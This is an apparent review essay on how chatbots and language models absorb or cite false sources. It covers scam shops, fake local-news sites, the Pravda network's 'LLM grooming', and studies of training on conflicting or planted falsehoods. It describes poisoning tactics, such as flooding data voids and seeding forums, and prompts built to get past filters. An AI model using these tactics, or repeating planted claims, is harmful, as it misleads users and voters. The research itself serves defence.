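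The assistants did worst on questions about regional shops and foreign deliveries, where 16% of answers included a risky site. ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini* explains that some brands have no shop in the country in question, and the assistant presented an unofficial site as the brand's own. When there is no official shop to find, the pages that match the user's question belong to impostors. Risky sites also appeared about twice as often for lesser-known brands as for famous ones.

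Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% gave a warning. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its cases, which implies that the other two did so in only about 3% of theirs. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* reports that a Google spokesperson responded to the study by stressing that Gemini provides links so that users can check its answers, but a link to the fake shop itself does not help them do that.

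### Campaign sites that look like newspapers

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, someone set up 37 websites promoting political candidates, most of them Democrats. Ten posed as local newspapers. One of these, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate for Congress. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that the owner registered all but one of the sites within eight minutes. The Democrats' House campaign committee denied involvement, and NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites.

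NPR's reporters asked ChatGPT and Gemini 37 questions about ten congressional races, each question once. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, 17 of which cited one of the fake newspapers, often alongside respectable sources. When the reporters asked about five candidates for city councils in Michigan, ChatGPT cited the network every time. Gemini never cited it, though it refused to answer seven questions.

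The sites' design probably helped. They explicitly allow AI companies' crawlers, which many real newspapers block, and they present much of their material as questions and answers, which chatbots tend to cite. Their articles also link to voting records and mainstream reports, so someone checking individual facts might find little wrong. The sites mislead readers about who is writing and by leaving things out, and a measure of accuracy can miss both.

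More than one party uses the tactic. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes a Washington Post test of the Ballot Brief, an election guide that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established non-profit organisations but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests, so an assistant that passes such a test may fail it a month later.

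### The Pravda network

The longest dispute about planted sources concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The sites mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). One of them attracts fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, The Decoder reports. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, argued that the network was really aimed at machines. In Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the project's researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for spreading propaganda so widely that language models absorb and repeat it.

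In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from a Russian disinformation network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

A month later, an academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found a far lower figure. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two cities, in four separate sessions per city, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Copilot gave nearly all of those links, which appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as ones about details of alleged biological laboratories that only Pravda sites had reported. The study attributes the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. It criticises NewsGuard for using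 obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing the full set, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

NewsGuard defends its methods in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, saying that it deliberately tests chatbots where the stakes are highest, with leading questions and requests a propagandist would make. It adds that later replications find fewer errors because reliable outlets have since covered the claims, whereas its own audits test claims in the month they are spreading. That is a fair point about the monthly audits, but the 15 Pravda stories went back as far as April 2022. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest because, as Pew Research Center notes, it is launching a chatbot that uses only sources it rates as reliable. The opposing estimate of 5% comes from 13 prompts, which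 are too few to support a general rate.

The two explanations overlap, because a data void is a gap on the web and grooming is one way to exploit it. Lawfare describes propaganda stories that saturate fringe sites until AI systems searching for them find little else. The explanations have different implications for training, however. If the network had changed what models learn, its falsehoods should also appear in answers to broad questions and in answers without links. The academic study found no Pravda links in answers about its three broad claims. But of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, only four used a Pravda link as support, and about two thirds of the 21 came from Gemini. The other 17 may have drawn on other websites or on training data, and auditing links can't show which.

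In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, all less than eight months old. Half of the questions assumed that the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers that got something right, so it isn't comparable with either the 33% or the 5%. The chatbots also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Microsoft Bing's AI summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

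Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This supports the data-void explanation and makes deliberate flooding more worrying, because one group can easily add questionable sources. New false stories also have no debunking when they first appear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that in October 2026 Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false accusations from a Russia-linked video about a Texas Senate candidate.

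### Bad retrieval or bad judgement?

The shopping test and the academic study of the Pravda network both measured how often doubtful sources appeared in answers and how often the model accepted them when they did. Multiplying the two rates in each study gives the share of all answers that relied on a doubtful source.

| Test | A doubtful site appears | The answer relies on it when it appears | Share of all answers |
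|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, September 2026 | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| Pravda claims, April 2025 | 8% | 12% | 1% |

Doubtful sites appeared about equally often in both tests, but the assistants recommended fake or dead shops far more readily than they endorsed Russian propaganda. This may be because journalists have written a lot about the propaganda, while a new fake shop looks much like a real one. Even so, of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing the claim, a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly flagged the site as a source of disinformation.

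How often a doubtful site appears depends mostly on retrieval, where assistants differ most. On identical shopping questions, the rate ranged from 4% to 15% across assistants. On the midterm questions, ChatGPT cited the campaign network about half the time and Gemini never did. Gemini's judgement may not explain all of that difference, because the first page of Google's ordinary search results didn't include the network either. If Gemini relied on similar rankings, it may never have had to judge those sites. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the pages Gemini retrieved but didn't cite.

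The evidence doesn't show exactly how much retrieval and the model's judgement each contribute, but retrieval probably explains most of the difference between assistants on the same questions. When a subject is well covered, good sources can make up for much of a model's poor judgement. In a data void, better ranking helps much less, because there may be no better page to find. The model then has to detect that its only source is a stranger's website, or that a brand has no shop in the customer's country, and tell the user.

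## How does ordinary training settle conflicts between true and false text?

The pages that mislead search assistants can also end up in pretraining data, along with pages that contradict them. The training loss does not favour the true pages, yet models answer most common factual questions correctly. Researchers have offered several explanations, but most no longer apply when many documents repeat the same falsehood.

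### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose ten documents discuss the same question in the same kind of setting, and nine say X while one says Y. If a model gives X a probability of q and Y the remainder, its average loss is:

loss = −0.9 × ln(q) − 0.1 × ln(1 − q)

If nine of ten documents say X and one disagrees, a model that gives X a probability of q has the lowest loss where 0.9/q equals 0.1/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.9. The loss is about 0.33 there, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.47 at q = 0.99, where the one dissenting document adds most of the loss. If the nine documents repeat a myth and the tenth corrects it, the best prediction is still 90% for the myth.

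*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this result. If every source is equally likely to answer each question, the model with the lowest loss assigns each answer the average of the probabilities that the sources give it. A model that picks its answers at random according to those probabilities can't be more accurate than its best source. Developers can change how it picks with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example outputs X 90% of the time. Close to 0, it picks its most likely answer almost every time, so its output nearly always matches a majority vote of the documents, which is X.

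Real documents often come from different settings, so a model can learn to predict one claim in newspaper articles and a conflicting claim in forum posts. A user's question may resemble neither, so the answer also depends on which kind of text the model predicts will follow the question.

### Why the most common answer is often right

The simplest explanation for models' accuracy is that people repeat truths more often than any particular falsehood. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much repetition matters. The researchers counted the documents in OLMo 7B's public pretraining data that contained both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". Across 1,197 facts in 12 languages, the chance that the model recalled a fact correctly had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of this count. In English, a rule that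 predicted success for any fact with at least 108 such documents was right 82% of the time.

The study shows that models learn frequently mentioned facts better, but the explanation also needs truths to outnumber falsehoods, which the study didn't test. It counted every document that mentions both France and Paris, whatever the document says about them, and didn't separately count documents that name a wrong capital. Models can also get rare facts wrong even if all of the training text is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a pretrained model should be expected to make up at least 20% of birthdays.

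A model can also favor the true answer when most documents are wrong, because people who don't know an answer often get it wrong in different ways. Suppose 40 of 100 documents give the right date for a battle, and the other 60 are spread evenly over 12 wrong dates. A model that matches these frequencies assigns a probability of 40% to the right date and 5% to each wrong one, so its top answer is right. If all 60 gave the same wrong date, its top answer would be wrong.

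In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented facts. They simulated 100 writers who each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early model, on 10 million of their paragraphs. The model was right more than 80% of the time when it gave its most likely answer, but its accuracy stayed close to the writers' 20% when its answers were sampled at a temperature of 1.

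Zhang and colleagues studied real human errors by training models on the moves of online chess games, using only players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500 when the temperature was close to 0. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often better than what any one of them would reliably play. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in its data.

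In many subjects the errors are not independent, because non-experts often share the same misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they explain that a model can still do well when experts write most of the text on a subject. If lawyers write most of the text about law, their answers will be the most common even when everyone else shares one mistake. In simulations where each writer knew at most 10% of the facts, the model could still become highly accurate if there were enough writers and they mostly wrote about what they knew. Writers probably do this for contract law, but they may well not for miracle cures, since the people who sell them have more reason to write about them than doctors do.

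### Telling kinds of text apart

A model might learn which kinds of author tend to be right, as well as how often each claim appears. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful authors share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model learns to represent them as a group, or "persona". The model could then use this representation to predict what a member of the group will say on a new subject.

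They tested Alpaca, an early chat model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity as it read a question, before it answered. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, modestly better than chance. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions then raised its rate of truthful answers on other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the rate to 10%. The training questions contained no information about the test questions, so fine-tuning must have changed something more general in the model.

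The model could have produced that general change by learning to disagree more, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. Joshi and colleagues checked this with 83 misconceptions from another collection. Truthful fine-tuning raised the rate on these only from 54% to 59%, which is well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%. The clearest evidence of transfer is therefore that a model can learn to be *less* truthful in general.

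In a smaller experiment on where such groups come from, Joshi and colleagues trained tiny models on equations labelled with their authors, in which each arithmetic symbol had a true and a false meaning. When some authors were truthful about nearly every symbol, the models correctly predicted that a new truthful author would use a symbol's true meaning, even though they had never seen that author use the symbol. When each author was truthful about different symbols, the models showed no clear pattern. Models trained on data with a truthful group also encoded both the true and the false result of an equation, whichever author wrote it. If large models do the same, fine-tuning for truthfulness may only have to change which result they output.

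A related idea doesn't depend on recognisable authors. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) assume that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that can detect that the first claim is false can predict the second one better, so ordinary training rewards it for developing an internal signal of truth.

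Researchers trained a small model on pairs of facts. Both facts in a pair were usually correct, but in some pairs both were random. The model memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 training batches, but its internal activity began to separate true pairs from false ones only after about 7,500. This change was abrupt, and around the same time the model became less confident of the correct second fact when the first was wrong.

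Llama 3 8B, a full-sized language model, behaves similarly. The correct ending of a factual statement was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. A simple classifier could tell true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy, using the activity in the model's middle and later layers. This signal affects the model's answers, because when Ravfogel and colleagues pushed the internal activity in the "true" direction, the correct ending tended to become more likely again, even after false sentences.

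The evidence that real falsehoods cluster is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, 2.1% of events were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether an event took place, so an article that correctly reports that a strike was called off also contains a "false" event. The figure is therefore weak evidence that false claims cluster.

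A larger limitation is that "truth" in these experiments means the most frequent answer in the training data. If most documents repeat the same myth, this kind of internal signal would mark the myth as true and its correction as false. Style isn't an independent check either, because a model's preference for a style can also depend on how often that style agrees with the majority. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of invented people and found that it favoured newspaper-style versions over novel-style ones in 64% of comparisons. They could reverse this preference by adding data in which the novel-style versions usually agreed with the majority. A model can learn to trust particular named sources in much the same way.

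### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours truth when true and false texts are equally common. The data contained 5,000 mathematics problems of four types, including arithmetic and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each version.

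The usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This exaggerates the preference for truth when there are several possible errors. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions, and a model gives the correct one 50% and divides the other 50% equally among the errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct solution wins every comparison, although the model considers it no more likely than not. Krestnikov's corrected share avoids this by adding up all the errors:

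corrected share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over every possible error)

A model that only matches the frequencies in the data scores exactly 50%, however many errors are possible. The table compares the two measures.

| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution wins the pairwise test | Random errors: corrected share | One false rule: corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
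| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model's preference for truth over random errors is a modest nine points above chance, not the 37 that the pairwise test suggests. The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred errors, because models of that size give some probability to solutions they have never seen, and the corrected share counts all of it against the truth. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems without any false rule, the smallest still had a share of only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

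The models showed no preference for truth over a consistent false rule at any size. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%. A further experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave a similar result, with shares of about 54 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against one false rule. The preference for truth didn't grow with size in this range, though even these models are far smaller than the ones people use.

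The title refers to a theory about compression, which Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown and now treats only as the motivation for the experiments. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, and a long list of unrelated errors takes more information to store than one rule. The first version of the paper presented this as the reason for the preference. Its main evidence was that the correct solution's success in the pairwise test rose from 47% to 79% when the errors came from two false rules instead of one. But the corrected share stayed at 48%, so the rise came only from dividing the errors between two forms. A second experiment, which varied how much information a false rule required, failed in the same way.

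The predictability of the errors may matter more. When the wrong solution depended on a single digit that the larger models could read from the problem, the corrected share fell to between 43% and 45%. But the correct solution was still more likely than the specific error in the data, and the results can't show whether the models had moved toward the false system or had just become less sure of the right answer. The main result also has an unexplained exception. When a false rule of a different design spoiled only the first multiplication in a calculation, the correct solution prevailed, with a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters.

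The pairwise test is still useful because a model set to give its most likely answer only needs to rank the truth first. The largest models solved 53% of new problems after training with random errors, but only 36% after training with consistent ones. Random errors may have led to better results here simply because they competed with one another, as they did for Abreu and colleagues.

### Myths and coordinated falsehoods

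A popular myth resembles Krestnikov's false rule more than the random errors. People who believe it give the same wrong answer, often with the same supporting story, so their errors don't cancel out. When errors were consistent, the model preferred the more common solution. It chose the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had a corrected share of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

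The same weakness appeared in ordinary prose. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered text preferred the originals in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

Pretraining is therefore a poor defence against widespread myths, unless corrections are also widespread. Even then, a text that debunks a myth also repeats it, and a model may or may not learn from the label "false". Later stages of training can do more. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that use people's or models' preferences between answers to reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Current chatbots may reject famous myths more because of these later stages than because of any tendency to favour true text in pretraining. This protection is less certain for myths that no developer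 has thought to test.

Someone who wants to spread a falsehood can make sure its copies agree. Small numbers of planted documents can affect even large models, according to research that Krestnikov cites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that public discussion areas on websites are a feasible way to get such documents into training data. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, which depends on a claim's share of the text about the same question rather than its share of the whole corpus, so a few pages can form a majority in a data void.

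### From a false answer to a false decision

A model trained on false text may answer a direct question wrongly without the error affecting everything else it does. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per country. They trained control copies on equally many true statements. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the true and false capitals in five simple sentences. The models trained on false statements gave the false capital a higher probability in 95.8 to 100% of cases. The test compares only two answers, so it doesn't show how often a model would write the false one by itself.

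The later decision was a game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model never saw the cards together. It answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted the answers, so any difference in the choice had to come from the model's answers. Compared with truthful training, false training raised the rate of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The table shows five of the eight models.

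| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False choices in the game, after true → false training | Correct choices in the game, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
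| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The game's rule explains part of the gap, since it can correct one wrong answer out of seven. But the gap existed before the rule was applied. On single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the answer that fit the false capital only 42% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% after truthful training. The models seem to have learned to complete a certain kind of sentence without fully replacing what they knew. That would also fit the different result from Slocum and colleagues, who trained a model on 40,000 varied documents per fact and found that it used the false fact in indirect questions too. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the variety of the documents is only a likely explanation.

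Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its false choices rose by only 10 points, so counting only those would understate the loss of accuracy. The rest of its new errors were choices of other cities, which the rule can produce when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin.

A correct direct answer could also be misleading, because it doesn't show how strongly the model prefers that answer. In a test with 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but its preference had almost disappeared. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training turned a correct choice into the false one.

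Training a model to give the right answer didn't always fix the decisions that depended on it. Tian and Rizoiu took models trained on false statements about capitals and trained them further on the true ones. The models then preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same further training. These results come from three runs of one type of model, in which the false statements had replaced the true ones. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones instead, accuracy in the game after correction was 82.7%.

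A case of real misinformation suggests why the wording of a test matters. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that New South Wales police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police said 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on such posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183.

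They then varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages gave the correct figure of 24 but referred to "arrests for arson", the model repeated the arson claim in 58% of its answers. It never made that claim when the passages gave the false figure of 183 but described the charges correctly. Checking only for the wrong number would have missed more than half of the false answers in the first test.

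## Can a model learn during training which sources to believe?

If hundreds of documents mention a fact, a model can learn the most common version. But many facts appear only once or twice, and people judge those partly by their source. Someone who has often found an encyclopedia right will usually believe a new article in it without checking. A model would do something similar if it learned more from new documents whose sources had agreed with the rest of its training data. The training loss doesn't explicitly require this, but ordinary training can produce it, at least on a small scale.

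Researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and some training methods are designed to produce it by finding starting parameters that make later training especially effective. It is implicit when ordinary training changes how a model learns from later documents.

### Two tags with different records

The first clear demonstration came from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing each name with a meaningless alias such as "xyz". Some training documents were questions and answers about an alias, such as what xyz did for a living. Others were definitions linking an alias to a person. Each definition began with a tag, a random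 string of six characters that stood in for a source. The model can't have learned anything about these strings in pretraining, so any difference in how it treated them had to come from fine-tuning.

In the first stage of training, definitions under one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions under the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, without any questions and answers.

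| Stage | Tag | Definition | Answers in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | xyz was a queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | abc lived in the UK |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

The second stage had no questions, so the model had no evidence about whether the new definitions were right, and it could not lower its training loss by learning more from one tag than from the other. The researchers then asked it about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition. The model did better on aliases with the reliable tag. For example, it tended to answer questions about bgn as if bgn were Darwin, but was less likely to say that qwe was a scientist.

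The model's training loss was nearly identical on both kinds of definition, so it had memorised them equally well. But it internalised one kind more than the other, meaning that the content had more effect on its answers to other questions. The gap was wider, though overall accuracy was lower, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, a type of question the model had never seen in training.

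Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant. It appeared consistently over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. Even in the first stage, the model did not learn to completely ignore definitions marked with the unreliable tag. Its accuracy on held-out questions was slightly lower for aliases with false definitions than for aliases with no definition. The researchers suspect that seeing an alias next to a name was enough to create some association between them.

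### How reliable does the source have to be?

Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition was true. When half the definitions under each tag were true, the model treated the tags alike. As the reliable tag became more accurate and the unreliable one less so, the difference in how the model treated them grew.

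When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95% of the time, the model internalised *false* definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. This is worrying because the training data also included five questions and answers about each alias in this comparison, and the model gave the source's record more weight than that evidence. Someone who knew five facts about abc that didn't fit Socrates should reject the claim that abc is Socrates, even from a very good source.

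*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar experiment with GPT-3, a much larger model with 175 billion parameters. In the training data, two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, made conflicting claims about what each of 60 fictional chatbots did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included a description with no source attached, which agreed with one of the two sources. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the conflicting claims.

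| Unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 strongly favoured the more reliable source even when that source was right only three quarters of the time. This effect looks much bigger than the one in Pythia, but the tests measure different things. GPT-3 had to choose between two rival claims, so a slight preference could determine its answer. Pythia was given only one definition of each new alias, and the test measured how much it had learned from that definition.

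The GPT-3 result is also easier to explain without any change in how the model learns. All the descriptions were in the same training set, and the unsourced ones usually matched TechNews. A model that had learned this pattern could recall what TechNews had said when giving a description without a source. The researchers also tested whether the model would *act* like the chatbot described by the more reliable source, but the early results were inconclusive.

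### Where the effect appears

Larger Pythia models showed more implicit meta-learning, with the effect first noticeable at 1 billion parameters. One reason may be that the test depends on background knowledge. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that a definition is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, and with a second set of questions, about films, books and other creative works. The effect was just as strong when they trained on both stages' data at once.

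They also count T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as a replication, but its detailed results are much weaker. The effect did not appear for creative works when they trained the model in two stages. One-stage training seemed to produce some effect, but accuracy fell during training and they could not tell what was happening.

The effect depended heavily on word order. It appeared with the standard order of tag, alias, name, and also with alias, tag, name. When the person's name was not last, it disappeared on the direct questions about names, though the order alias, name, tag still produced a weak effect on questions like those in training. This makes sense for a model that learns by predicting the next word. If the name comes before the alias, the model learns to predict xyz from Cleopatra, but the test requires predicting Cleopatra from xyz. Models often fail to reverse a link in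 this way, a weakness known as the reversal curse. If the tag comes after the name, the model predicts the name before it reads the tag.

The effect does not require pretraining on ordinary language. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on a number game, where each alias stood for an integer and questions asked whether that integer was in a list. The effect was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs. With more training questions per alias, the model answered 99% of new questions correctly, but the definitions no longer affected its accuracy. It could presumably work out each number from the questions alone, which suggests that a source's reliability affects learning only when the model needs the information the source provides.

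A vision model with 28.6 million parameters showed the effect too. Its aliases were grids of handwritten digits, and each digit had a hidden label. In the definitions, a row of black and white squares at the top of the image was the tag, and the model learned the labels of all the digits. In the questions, which had no tag, it had to predict the label of one highlighted digit. The effect grew with the number of aliases in the training data and was clear with 50 or more. Implicit meta-learning is therefore not specific to text, but this setup was highly artificial.

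### A tag the model had never seen

In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also included definitions with a third tag, which had not appeared in the first stage. When they asked the model for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. This result doesn't fit a simple explanation based on trust, and the researchers say they are unsure how to explain it.

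If the new tag shows how well the model learns from an unknown source, the main result may reflect distrust more than trust. The first stage would have made the model learn much less from the unreliable tag but no more from the reliable one. This can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers trained the model on both stages' data together, the reliable tag did better than the new one, so the order of training must matter in some way.

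This result limits what we can conclude from the experiment about real sources. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn to treat two sources differently, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a good record makes a model learn more from a source than it would from an unknown one.

### Aligned gradients

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which could both contribute. The first involves the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on an example. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

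An update that improves the model's prediction of a definition also changes its answers to questions. With plain gradient descent, the effect on a question's loss after one small step is approximately:

change in the question's loss ≈ −(step size) × (g_definition · g_question)

Here g is a gradient, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and the step size is 0.1. If the definition's gradient is (1, 0) and the question's is (0.6, 0.8), the sum is 0.6, so learning the definition lowers the question's loss by about 0.06. If the question's gradient is (0, 1) instead, the sum is 0, and learning the definition has almost no effect on the answer.

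The hypothesis has three steps. First, training on small random batches tends to produce parameters for which different examples have similar gradients, as earlier research has argued. Second, similar gradients for a definition and its questions do little harm when the definition has the reliable tag, because both support the same answers. They do more harm when it has the unreliable tag, because learning the definition would make the model worse at the questions. Third, this difference carries over to new definitions, so an update on one with the reliable tag changes the model's answers to related questions more than an update on one with the unreliable tag.

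To test this, the researchers measured gradients for the new definitions and their questions before the model had trained on either. They compared the gradients using cosine similarity, which divides the sum in the formula by the lengths of both gradients. The gradients were more similar for the reliable tag, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the squared distance between the gradients was about the same for both tags, or possibly larger for the reliable one. The researchers think this is because gradients for the reliable tag were larger, and two large gradients can point in a similar direction but still be far apart.

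They also varied the batch size, because the tendency toward similar gradients should be weaker in larger batches. The effect shrank as batches grew, and it almost disappeared when each update used nearly all the data. But the model's general accuracy also fell, so the larger batches may just have made it learn less overall.

Even the cosine result is only a limited explanation. By the formula above, having similar gradients is nearly the same as internalising a definition for a single small step, so we would expect them in a model that learns more from the reliable tag. The result doesn't explain why the first stage produces this similarity, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether small random batches are the cause.

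### Selective retrieval

The other proposed mechanism concerns how the model uses what it has stored. On this account, the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different ways. During the first stage, it would learn to retrieve definitions with the reliable tag when it answers questions, because they help, and to ignore the others. New definitions would be stored near old ones with the same tag, so the model would retrieve or ignore them accordingly. It would then have learned both kinds of definition equally well but would use only those with the reliable tag.

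This would fit the nearly identical training losses. But if the model chooses what to retrieve according to the tag, its internal activity should contain some trace of the tag when it answers a question about an alias. With the standard word order, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict the tag from that activity, failed to find one. It could not even tell whether an alias had been defined, yet implicit meta-learning occurred with this word order.

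The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag. In that order, the model has to predict the tag from the alias during training, so it learns to associate the alias with the tag. The standard order doesn't require that prediction. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the model could represent it nonlinearly. Still, Krasheninnikov, in a July 2024 summary with the same title as the paper, concludes that the selective retrieval hypothesis is "wrong / incomplete as stated".

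A revised version of this explanation may still hold. The model might always search where it stores definitions with the reliable tag, and retrieve only noise for any alias that has no definition there, so it would not need information about the alias's tag. The researchers find this plausible, but it is odd that a probe couldn't distinguish noise from a real definition.

Later work shows that models can retain some information about where a fact came from, even when that information has no obvious use. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six similar sets of facts about aliases, one after another. A linear probe could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more rounds of training on all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, against 50% for guessing. With extra training, the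 model could also report which of two stages an alias came from with about 80% accuracy.

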